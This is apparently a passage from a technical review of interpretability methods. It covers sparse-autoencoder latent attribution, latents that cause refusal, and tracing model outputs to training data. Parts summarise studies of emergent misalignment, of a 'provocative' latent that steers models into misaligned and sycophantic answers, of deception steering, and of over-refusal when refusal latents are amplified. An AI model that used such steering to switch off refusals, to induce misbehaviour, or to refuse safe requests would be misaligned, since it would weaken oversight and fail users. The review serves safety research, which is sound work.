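| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 0.043 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 0.009 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0.010 | 0 |

The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error had no identifiable safety latents. $L_{0,0.25}$ ranked the five SAEs correctly, and ICDF misordered only the last two. But both scores can pick up latents that fire at random. A latent that fired on a random half of all queries would fire on only the original query in about a quarter of the pairs, right at the threshold. The researchers later filter out such latents by also requiring a large enough share of a latent's firings to be on the original queries.

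Weng and colleagues also reduced the cost of checking explanations by 55%. The usual check has a language model predict a latent's activation on every token from its written explanation. They divided each text into segments and asked only whether the latent would fire in each one, which gave similar scores. They released explanations for 1,758 safety-related latents. These latents concern sensitive subjects, so finding latents for the model's own conduct would require different pairs, such as a lie and an honest answer to the same question.

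### Latents that the provider withholds

A concept may also be missing because the provider removed its latent. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) states that Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the latents from its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B and about 30% from its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. Both figures include dead latents, which never fire, so the number of harmful latents removed is unclear. Goodfire's safety policy lists dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours as reasons for removal.

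For the 70B model, 3.5% of 65,536 latents is about 2,300. If Goodfire's figure applies to the version that Jiang and colleagues used, the removals explain only a little over half of its 4,015 missing descriptions.

The removals matter for experiments that used this SAE to look for deception. Some latents with deception-related labels remained, since DeLeeuw and colleagues steered with them, but the most relevant ones could be among those Goodfire removed as malicious. According to the model card, Goodfire gives safety researchers access to the removed latents on request. A developer who finds no suitable latent in the public version should ask for them before concluding that the SAE never learned the concept.

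## Which features cause the behaviour: evidence from feature attribution

IDF, BM25 and contrast scores rank latents by when they fire, which may not reflect their effect on the output. Ablation measures that effect directly, but it requires a separate run of the model for every latent and every text. Feature attribution uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. A developer can then rank every latent in the dictionary by estimated effect and test only the top ones by ablation or steering.

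### A first-order estimate

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) starts from a prompt and a completion $C$, the model's reply. The loss $L$ is the negative log of the probability the model gave $C$. At each prompt token $t$ the model has an activation vector $\mathbf{a}_t$, and the dot product $\mathbf{a}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$ measures how far this vector points along $\mathbf{d}_i$, the direction of latent $i$.

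Mean ablation replaces the activation's projection onto a latent's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ with its average over a large set of prompts, $\bar{\mathbf{a}} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the loss rises, the completion has become less likely, so the latent had been helping to produce it. The team typically uses an SAE with two million latents, so testing every latent on 70 completions would take at least 140 million runs.

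The estimate avoids this by treating the loss as a straight line near the actual activation. The gradient $\mathbf{g}_t$ shows how the loss responds to small changes in $\mathbf{a}_t$, so the slope along the latent's direction is $\mathbf{g}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$. Mean ablation moves the value by $(\bar{\mathbf{a}} - \mathbf{a}_t) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$. Multiplying the slope by this distance gives the approximate change in the loss, which is the latent's attribution:

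$$\delta_{i,t} = -(\mathbf{g}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{a}_t - \bar{\mathbf{a}}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model provide the gradient for all latents. Four invented latents show how the result differs from IDF (base 2):

| Latent | Share of texts it fires on | IDF | Value here | Average value | Slope of the loss | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
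| Always on, at its usual level | 100% | 0 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Always on, unusually strong here | 100% | 0 | 7 | 5 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Rare, affects the output | 0.01% | 13.3 | 2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Rare, no effect on the output | 0.01% | 13.3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attribution of 0.4 means that mean ablation would raise the loss by about 0.4, which cuts the probability of the completion by a third. A latent that is always active at its average level scores zero however steep the slope, because mean ablation would not change it. Attribution therefore removes constant activity without using rarity. Removing constant activity was the clearest benefit of IDF in the matching experiments. Attribution also keeps the second latent, which IDF would discard, so dense latents such as those Sun and colleagues studied can still score highly when they are unusually strong.

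The formula leaves out the SAE's encoder, so a latent can get a score even when it doesn't fire. This happens when the activation points partly in the latent's direction. It might help with latents that fail to fire on their own concept, but some of the score may be due to another latent with a similar direction.

To focus on one behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing take a second completion $C'$ of the same prompt, one that does not show the behaviour, and subtract its attribution. The activations on the prompt are the same in both cases, because the model processes the prompt before it writes anything. The difference is therefore

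$$-\big((\mathbf{g}_t^{C} - \mathbf{g}_t^{C'}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big)\,\big((\mathbf{a}_t - \bar{\mathbf{a}}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

and only the gradients can tell the two completions apart. A contrast score computed on these prompt tokens would be zero for every latent. The subtraction also cancels latents that make both completions equally likely, such as one that simply makes the model answer in English. The researchers average the result over all the prompt's tokens and over many pairs.

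The gradient alone finds latents that could produce the completion if someone increased their activity, whether or not they were active. Attribution also requires an unusual level of activity, so it finds latents that did contribute. For this reason, Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend computing attribution on text that the model itself wrote.

The straight-line assumption can fail. If a latent has already pushed the probability of a refusal to 99.9%, a slightly weaker activation would hardly change the loss, so the slope is close to zero. Attribution could then miss the latent even if removing it completely would stop the refusal. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the latent's actual and average activation, which takes more compute.

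### Misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompt

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first applied the method to a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The training had also made it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They collected 35 pairs of completions from prompts that sometimes led to misaligned answers and sometimes to aligned ones, then selected the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference. Many of these had directions close to those of words such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy".

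They then steered with each latent separately, turning it down in the misaligned model or up in another model that showed no misaligned behaviour, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. For comparison, they tested the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned and the aligned model, which is how the group's earlier work selected latents. More latents from the attribution list could steer the models towards or away from misalignment, and the average change was larger.

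A second experiment used a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. With 148 pairs of completions, attribution again selected more latents that changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

Both experiments support using attribution to choose latents for steering. They don't show that attribution beats a contrast score computed on the same responses, because the activation list came from comparing two models, while the attribution list came from paired answers by one model. Attribution is more practical in one respect, since it can select latents without a second, well-behaved model.

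The same latent ranked first in both experiments. It was also the strongest of all the latents tested at making the aligned models misbehave, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The researchers call it the "provocative" feature. Its direction is close to words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and steering with it produces inflammatory text.

The web texts that activate this latent most strongly are long political arguments about subjects such as governance and public policy, so it is not specific to misalignment. Used as a detector, it would presumably flag many heated but honest opinion pieces, and a search that kept only latents specific to misaligned answers might well have discarded it. The post does not give the latent's firing frequency, so its IDF is unknown.

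### Why activity alone cannot determine an effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that scores based on observed activity generally cannot determine what an intervention will do. This is because natural text shows how a model behaves only for the activations the text produces, and an intervention can push the activation in a direction that never varied in that text.

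Suppose that two prompts produce the activations $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, and that the logarithm of the answer's probability is −2 for the first and −1 for the second. These observations fit

$$F(x_1, x_2) = 0.5\,x_1 - 2.5 + c\,x_2$$

for any value of $c$, because $x_2$ was zero both times. An intervention that raises $x_2$ by 1 changes the output by $c$, which could be large, zero or negative. Any score computed from the two observations is the same in all of these cases, so it cannot reveal even the direction of the effect.

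The result applies when an intervention's average change lies at least partly outside the directions in which the observed activations vary. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, each group had at most eleven comparable prompts, so their activations varied in at most ten directions. Nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside those directions. A large and varied corpus would cover many more directions, so the theorem would have less force.

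The paper doesn't mention IDF, but IDF is a score of this kind, with the additional weakness that it doesn't depend on the model's output. Suppose two models are identical up to the SAE's layer and differ after it. On a fixed background corpus, every latent fires on the same texts in both models, so it has the same IDF in both. Yet ablating a latent might stop refusals in one model and do nothing in the other. A larger corpus would not reveal this difference, and BM25 weights have the same limitation.

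Guo and colleagues then measured the size of the problem in practice, using four model-SAE pairs. In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An importance score based on observed activity ranked one latent first out of 39, but ablating it only raised the probability to 0.353. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. Gradients predicted both results closely. The researchers chose this example afterwards as an illustration, so the aggregate figures are better evidence.

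For ablations of single latents, gradients correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, which predicts the effect of an ablation by fitting the relation between a latent's direction and the output across prompts, was right in only 17% to 35% of cases. This is worse than guessing, but the probe often predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. The probe read only the last token of the prompt, so it could not predict any effect for a latent that was active only on earlier tokens.

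When the probe did predict a noticeable change, its prediction had the same sign as the attribution for 13 of 24 latents on GPT-2, about what guessing would give, and for 17 of 20 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, it tended to overestimate the size of the effect.

### Averages hide the effects of rare latents

Rarely firing latents need particular care. The average effect of ablating a latent is not the product of its average activation and the model's average sensitivity to it, because the two may rise together. Guo and colleagues separate these parts. With $z$ for the latent's activation and $\Gamma$ for the slope of the output along its direction, the first-order effect of setting the latent to zero at one token position is

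$$-\mathbb{E}[z\,\Gamma] = -\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[\Gamma] - \mathrm{cov}(z, \Gamma)$$

Suppose a latent fires on one prompt in 100, with an activation of 10, and the slope is 0.5 on that prompt and zero on all the others. The average activation is 0.1 and the average slope is 0.005, so using their product to estimate the effect gives −0.0005. The true average effect is −0.05, a hundred times as large, and almost all of it comes from the covariance between activation and slope.

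In the experiments, the covariance term was larger than the other term for 17% to 52% of the latents, depending on the model. A developer looking for the causes of a rare behaviour should therefore multiply the slope by the activation on each prompt before averaging, as the OpenAI formula does. It would be better to average over the target set than over all outputs, because even a correct average over all outputs would be tiny for a latent that matters in only one output in 10,000.

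### Choosing latents by estimated effect

Guo and colleagues also tested attribution as a way to choose latents. For each model and task, they selected up to ten latents by each of several methods, ablated each set on new prompts, and measured the average change in the output. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the set chosen by attribution had a larger effect than the sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by probe coefficients.

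Attribution's advantage over a simple contrast score was less clear. The contrast score is the difference in a feature's average activation between prompts with high and low probabilities for the right answer. Attribution had the larger effect in 24 of 28 cases, but the overall difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of methods compared. On Gemma 2 2B the two were practically equal. This comparison is fairer than OpenAI's because both methods used the same prompts. But it somewhat favours attribution, because the researchers chose the attribution sets to maximise the predicted effect and then judged all the sets by the size of the actual effect, although a larger effect isn't necessarily more useful.

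Attribution became less reliable as the interventions grew stronger. In a related test, the researchers checked how often the latent with the highest attribution also had the largest steering effect per unit of change. With small steps, it did in all 28 cases. This fell to 16 cases when the step was as large as the latent's maximum activation, and to five when it was five times that size. Random choice would have succeeded in about three. Steering that visibly changes behaviour often uses large steps, so attribution can help choose which latents to test but can't replace the test.

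The eleven tasks covered facts, word puzzles, patterns in the prompt and arithmetic, and none concerned safety. Each had a known answer whose probability the researchers could measure, whereas refusal and deception involve whole responses, which can take many forms.

### Latents that cause refusal

Refusal is a harder test for attribution because a refusal can run to several sentences. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for refusal latents in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the latents whose directions were most similar to the known refusal direction, then ranked these by their attribution to the first word of the reply. To validate the selection, they changed the activity of the chosen latents and checked whether the model became more or less likely to refuse.

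Yeo and colleagues found effective latents in both Llama and Gemma by first selecting latents similar to the refusal direction and then applying attribution. Attribution alone did much worse and often picked latents unrelated to refusal, because a score based on one word reflects anything that makes that word more likely. Similarity alone was enough on Llama but not on Gemma. OpenAI's method avoids the single-word problem by computing the loss over the whole completion. Yeo and colleagues selected and tested the latents on the same prompts, so this part of their study explains those refusals but doesn't show that the latents would work on new prompts.

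To separate latents for harm from latents for refusal, Yeo and colleagues then repeated the selection for seven categories of harmful request and compared the lists. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on every list, and the others varied with the category. The shared latents influenced refusal more than the category-specific latents did, even on requests from the matching category. The category-specific latents seem to act earlier. Intervening on them reduced the activity of the shared latents by about half, far more than intervening on random latents did. This fits Sonnet's methamphetamine refusal, where a general harm latent contributed most to the word "cannot".

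The shared latents probably also fire on more of the harmful prompts than the category-specific ones do. If so, IDF computed on those prompts would rank the shared latents lower. IDF computed on ordinary responses might rank both groups highly, without showing which group acts more directly on refusal.

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) looked more closely at the earlier stage. The researchers wrote three borderline requests that Gemma 2 2B normally answers, about hugging someone, testing a new bacterium in a laboratory and getting a client to pay. For each request, they used gradients to find the early latents that would most increase the refusal signal in a later layer. The top latents included one each for sexual content, infectious disease and scams.

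Turning up these latents made the model refuse and give reasons that matched each latent's topic. With the infectious disease latent, for instance, it warned about a "potentially dangerous pathogen". The project was planned for two weeks and later extended, and it used three handmade prompts and one small model. It relied only on gradients, so it found latents that could trigger a refusal, but these may not explain any refusal that actually happened.

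An earlier worry was that IDF would rank latents for a request's topic above those for refusal. These results partly reduce that worry, because some topic latents help cause refusals. But IDF gives the infectious disease latent the same weight as an equally rare latent for laboratory equipment that has no effect on refusal.

Yeo and colleagues also used the refusal latents to classify new prompts. They trained probes on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on plainly harmful requests and on harmful requests disguised as harmless ones. On Llama, the probe that used refusal latents scored 75% on average, compared with 51% for the dense probe. This appears to contradict Smith and colleagues' finding that dense probes work better.

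However, the test included only disguised requests that the model had complied with, and their correct label was "harmless". The dense probe labelled 97% of them as harmful, which lowered its score but is what a developer would want from a filter for harmful requests. The refusal latents better predicted how the model would treat a request, whereas Smith and colleagues measured whether probes could recognise harm, so the two results are compatible.

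### The cost of amplifying a refusal latent

An early experiment showed that a latent can control refusal but still be a poor way to make a model safer. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) took a single refusal by Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and found fewer than 100 latents active on at least two of its tokens. They amplified candidates from these one at a time and kept the one that most consistently increased refusals of unsafe requests.

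| | No change | Safety instruction in the prompt | Latent amplified | Latent amplified more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Phi-3 Mini scored lower on the tests because it made more mistakes rather than because it refused to answer. The researchers found no refusals in the test results. On the multiple-choice questions, the model picked option C far more often than the other options.

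The same list included a latent for Western philosophy, which had been active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Being active during a refusal therefore appears to be weak evidence of causing it. Amplifying the philosophy latent also lowered the test scores, sometimes more than amplifying refusal did. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that the damage reflects a general limitation of this kind of steering rather than an effect specific to safety. They suggested steering only when a separate classifier is unsure about a request.

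### Applying attribution to deception

A developer could apply OpenAI's method to deception, using prompts to which a model sometimes lies and sometimes answers honestly. Pairing a lie with an honest answer to the same prompt would remove one of the problems with contrast scores. If every prompt is about selling insurance, a latent for insurance is equally active before the lie and the honest answer. The latent scores highly only if it makes the lie more likely than the honest answer.

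The pairs would still differ in content as well as honesty. If the lie is that a meeting is on Tuesday and the truth is that it's on Wednesday, a latent for Tuesday might get a high score. Averaging over many unrelated prompts should reduce this effect, but a small set may not be enough. The method also needs reliable labels, which are hard to get for deception.

In their steering experiments, DeLeeuw and colleagues and Berg and colleagues mostly chose latents by their labels, so their mixed results don't show how well steering would work with latents chosen by attribution. OpenAI's "provocative" latent suggests that the most influential latent might not have "deception" in its label.

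### Comparing and grading interventions

Steering and ablation are the usual checks on attribution, but their results depend on the baseline used for comparison. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared interventions on SAE latents with dense steering, which changes the activations along one direction without using an SAE. On Gemma 2 9B, interventions on latents seemed to affect refusal more than dense steering did for the same total change to the activations. But the latents were all in one layer, while dense steering spread its change over every layer. Dense steering confined to the same layer had a larger effect than the interventions on latents.

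On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, the latents had a large advantage over dense steering spread across all layers. Luo and colleagues did not repeat the single-layer comparison on those models, so the advantage may have the same explanation there. For increasing refusal, they found that dense steering did less damage to other abilities. A comparison of latents chosen by IDF with latents chosen by attribution would need similar controls, with both sets in the same layer and changing the activations by a similar amount. Otherwise, one set may do better only because its intervention is stronger.

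Automated grading can also mislead. Strong interventions sometimes made the model produce garbled text, which a safety classifier labelled as harmful. A person checked 30 such responses and found that none meaningfully answered the request. On the smallest model, one automated judge rated 48% of the responses under one intervention as both harmful and coherent, while a second judge rated about 1% that way. OpenAI's study also used a language model to grade steered answers, so checking those grades with people or a second judge would strengthen it.

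A single test of ability may not reveal the damage either. When Luo and colleagues ablated 1,600 random latents in Gemma 2 9B, its MMLU score hardly changed, but its GSM8K score fell from 70% to 38%.

They also found that no single latent controlled refusal in Gemma 2 9B. Refusal depended on a large group of latents that each had very little effect individually. Attribution scores latents one at a time, so it could underestimate such a group's effect if its members substitute for one another.

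### Unstable attribution graphs

Attribution can also estimate how latents affect each other. An attribution graph links each latent to those it influences in later layers, and researchers use these graphs to trace how a model reaches an output. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found a weakness in the graphs for Top-K SAEs.

Suppose K is 2 and three latents in the next layer have scores of 3.0, 1.1 and 1.0. The SAE keeps the first two. If ablating an earlier latent lowers the second score by 0.2, to 0.9, the third latent takes its place:

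| | First latent | Second latent | Third latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ablation | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| After the ablation | 3.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Prediction of a standard graph | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The standard graph treats the set of selected latents as fixed, so it misses most of the change. Across five public pairs of SAEs for small Pythia models, ablating one latent changed which latents were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing the latent's activation by just 10% did so in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. In an SAE with a ReLU, where values fall smoothly to zero, latents switching on or off accounted for only about 5% of the change.

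Li proposed a corrected graph that adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects the top K again. On one pair of SAEs, the correction lowered the typical error from 0.74 to 0.12, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

The corrected graph predicted the latents better than the standard graph did, but it predicted the output worse. Li inserted the predicted latent values into the model and tested how well they reproduced the ablation's effect on the model's choice between verb forms, such as "is" and "are". The average error was 0.146 for the standard graph, 0.285 for the corrected one and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one latent replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction changes more than the model's activation does. In the real model, a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess, but the test left out that change.

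The graphs also depended on the SAE's training run. Li expressed the graph from one run in terms of the latents from another, and recovered 85% of it using all the second run's latents. With only the latents the second SAE had selected, the figure fell to 47%. Most of the missing part involved latents just below the cutoff. These tests used models with at most 160 million parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

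OpenAI's formula avoids this problem because it estimates a latent's effect on the model's output, without a second SAE in between. The cutoff still affects IDF, because document frequency counts a latent as present only if the SAE selects it. Two latents with almost identical scores can therefore have very different document frequencies if one usually falls just above the cutoff and the other just below it.

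## BM25 and gradient methods for tracing behaviour to training data

Gradient methods can estimate which training examples, as well as which latents, contributed to an output. If a model advises users on committing fraud, its developer could look for the examples that taught it to do so, remove them and retrain. The developer could also try this search with BM25, which compares only the words, using the output as the query and the training examples as the documents. Several studies have tried both approaches on the same data, so rarity weighting can be compared directly with methods that use a model's internals, although BM25 weights words rather than latents in these studies.

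A search of the training data can have two goals. Suppose a model completes "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with "USA". Someone checking the answer wants training texts that state this fact. A developer who wants to change what the model says needs the texts that made "USA" more likely, which could include pages about other American colleges.

### The influence score

Let $L(z)$ be the model's loss on a text $z$. If a training example $z_m$ had counted slightly more during training, by an amount $\epsilon$, the trained parameters would have moved by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the query $z_q$ gives the change in the query's loss. Without the minus sign and $\epsilon$, the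 result is the influence score, which is positive when the example helped to produce the output:

$$\mathcal{I}(z_q, z_m) = \nabla L(z_q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m)$$

The derivation assumes a convex loss and a model trained to the minimum, and language models meet neither condition. The Hessian also has an entry for every pair of parameters. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives a size of about 12 petabytes for the Hessian of BERT, which is small by current standards. Researchers therefore approximate the Hessian, often by averaging the product of each pair of gradient coordinates over many examples.

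### The inverse Hessian and IDF

The simplest approximation keeps only the diagonal, which holds the average squared value of each gradient coordinate. Dividing each coordinate by its average shrinks those that are large on many examples, much as IDF reduces the weight of common words.

Suppose a coordinate is 1 on a fraction $p$ of the examples and 0 on the rest. Its average square is $p$, so when it is 1 for both the query and a training example, it adds $1/p$ to the influence score. IDF would give it a weight of $\log(1/p)$.

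| Share of examples, $p$ | Inverse-Hessian weight, $1/p$ | IDF, $\log_2(1/p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 13.3 |

The inverse Hessian favours rarity far more strongly than IDF does. One match on the rarest coordinate counts as much as 100 matches on coordinates with $p = 0.01$, compared with two under IDF. Researchers usually add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal before inverting it, which limits the largest weights. Adding 0.001 would reduce the rarest coordinate's weight from 10,000 to about 909.

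This is only an analogy, and the two weights have different justifications. IDF estimates how relevant a word is, whereas the inverse Hessian gives less weight to a parameter that many examples already constrain, because one more example barely moves it. Real gradient coordinates also vary in size, so a coordinate that is rarely active but occasionally huge can get a low weight.

If two coordinates are always active together, IDF counts a match on them twice, while the inverse of the full Hessian counts it about once. BM25 double-counts in this way when latents for the same concept overlap.

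It is unclear how much the Hessian matters in practice. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that leaving it out hardly changed the ranking of training examples for BERT models trained to classify sentiment and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Simply choosing the examples with the most similar activations was also competitive when they removed the top examples and retrained.

### Tracing facts

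Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, fine-tuned a model on sentences with labelled facts, then tried to recover the sentences that stated each fact. BM25, which does not use the model, did better than both gradient and embedding methods. They suggested two reasons. The model may have learned many of the facts before fine-tuning, so the labelled sentences changed it little and left little signal in the gradients. The queries also shared many words with the sentences that answered them. On invented facts with more varied wording, the methods that used the model were much more competitive.

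This test covered only the first goal. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested for both goals on a model with 8 billion parameters. For 5,415 facts, they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and then all 365 million passages in the model's training data. To measure influence, they trained the model for one more step on each of the top ten retrieved texts separately and averaged the change in the probability of the correct answer. They also measured the mean reciprocal rank of the first text that stated the fact.

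| Method | Wikipedia: finds the fact | Wikipedia: change in probability | Training data: finds the fact | Training data: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar, their gradient method | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding texts that state the fact, but the texts TrackStar chose changed the model more. Even the Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%. The influence measure somewhat favours TrackStar because it relies on a single training step, which follows the gradient that TrackStar uses to rank the texts. It also measures what the model would learn from a text now, which may differ from what it learned when it first saw the text.

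Many of the influential texts helped the model guess a fact rather than stating it. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have learned to associate the name with Ethiopia. As models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar found more texts that stated the relevant fact, so finding influential texts and finding texts that state the fact may conflict less in stronger models.

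In TrackStar, correcting for common directions helped much less than scaling all gradients to the same length. On the Wikipedia sentences, scaling raised the reciprocal rank from 0.064 to 0.266, and corrections based on the optimiser's records and an approximate Hessian then raised it only to 0.295. Without the scaling, long irrelevant passages often came first because their gradients were large. BM25's history is similar, since length correction brought most of the gain in Robertson and Walker's tests.

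Estimating the Hessian mostly from the queries raised the score further, to 0.365. This estimate shrank directions related to the queries' shared wording, such as "is located in the following country". As with IDF, the result depended on which texts were used to determine what was common.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan et al., 2025) tested the second goal more directly by removing training examples and retraining. On a version of the 2022 task, using the small model Pythia-1B, BM25 placed 78% of the supporting examples in its top 50, compared with 23% for the best gradient method. But the model still got 49% of the facts right when retrained without BM25's top ten examples. It got 37% right when retrained without the top ten chosen by LESS, a gradient method that compares gradients by cosine after dividing each coordinate by its typical size. Two Llama models showed the same pattern.

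In a harder version, the researchers planted false answers, for example by replacing "Italy" with "Canada" in statements about various people and products. A model trained to say that an Italian cheese came from Canada might then say that an Italian businessman died in Canada. The two statements have few words in common, and BM25's share fell to 31%, compared with 50% for LESS.

### Token selection

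BM25's success therefore depends heavily on the dataset. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied one property at a time by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts. In one task, each new function always returned the same value, and 1 to 50 documents described it. A query such as "The output of f2(67) is" used wording that none of these documents contained. The score is the share of a function's $N$ documents that appear in the top $N$ results.

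With 50 functions, BM25 scored 1.00 throughout. TRAK, a gradient method, fell from 0.88 with one document per function to 0.07 with 50, and EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more closely, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. A further test added an equal number of distractors, short lines that copied the query's wording but named a different function. TRAK fell to zero and EK-FAC averaged 0.06, while BM25 still averaged 0.96.

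IDF helps explain BM25's resistance to the distractors. With 50 functions, each function's name occurs in 1% of the documents, so its IDF is 6.6 in base 2, while "output" occurs in about half of them and has an IDF of about 1. BM25 still fell to 0.89 in the largest collection, perhaps because some distractors contained the query's number, which is about as rare as a function's name.

The gradients did contain the information needed to find the right documents, but two standard choices obscured it. The usual training loss for a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the token's predicted probability. Its gradient is related to that of the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by

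$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

If the model predicts the crucial token with 99.9% confidence, the usual gradient is only a thousandth of the log-odds gradient. The token then contributes almost nothing to the score, because the model has learned the fact so well. Averaging over all the tokens in the document reduces its contribution further.

Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds gradients and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. They tested the simplest gradient method, the plain dot product, with distractors and 50 documents per function:

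| Gradient | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The two changes together raised the average scores of six gradient methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. Part of the original problem was that averaging the token scores overcorrected for length, which favoured the distractors, at about 12 tokens, over the real documents, at about 240. With log-odds gradients, the dot product scored 0.05 on average across all collection sizes when the researchers averaged the token scores, and 0.85 when they summed them.

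The changes helped less on a second task, where the model learned rules for sorting objects into two queues. EK-FAC's score rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while BM25 scored 1.00 because the queries and the relevant documents shared distinctive property words.

The log-odds change also helped on real facts. Removing the largest number of top-ranked examples and retraining lowered accuracy by 40% with TRAK's new ranking, compared with 8% with its old one. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference on these facts. The best number of tokens varied by task, and a developer without labelled examples would have no obvious way to choose it.

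### Format and style

Gradients can also match examples by their format rather than their content. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) rewrote five question-answering benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, lettered options and JSON, and measured the noise-corrected cosine similarity of the gradients in eight models. The similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks with the same type of format, but near zero between versions of the same benchmark in different types of format.

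They found a related bias in training examples that LESS had selected for three benchmarks. For a multiple-choice benchmark, LESS chose examples with single-letter answers 3.7 times as often as random selection from the pool would. The bias remained even though LESS divides each gradient coordinate by its typical size. Estimating the Hessian from examples in the target format might reduce it more, since a similar step reduced the effect of shared wording in TrackStar. However, selecting examples that match the format isn't always a mistake, because they may improve the model's score.

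BM25 is at a disadvantage when a developer wants to trace style, as some may. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents DABGO, a method that starts from a text the model generated. It trains one copy of the model to make the text more likely and another to make it less likely, then ranks the training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies. Each update divides the gradient by a diagonal estimate of its average square, so it also shrinks common directions.

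The researchers trained small models on Wikipedia to test facts and on Project Gutenberg books to test style. They measured influence as the percentage change in the generated text's probability, up or down, after one training step on the top examples.

| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Books, top 1 | Books, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
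| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

On Wikipedia, BM25 found the most influential single example and was close to DABGO over the top 20, but on the books it was far behind. An author's style probably depends more on common words and sentence structure than on rare words, and many passages contribute to it.

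BM25 also beat TrackStar on influence here, the reverse of what Chang and colleagues found. The models were much smaller than theirs, and this version of TrackStar did not estimate the Hessian from the queries. The queries were full generated sentences, which gave BM25 more words to match. In a retraining check on only four generated passages, removing the training data DABGO chose raised the loss more than removing what BM25, TrackStar or Gecko chose.

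### Finding toxic training examples

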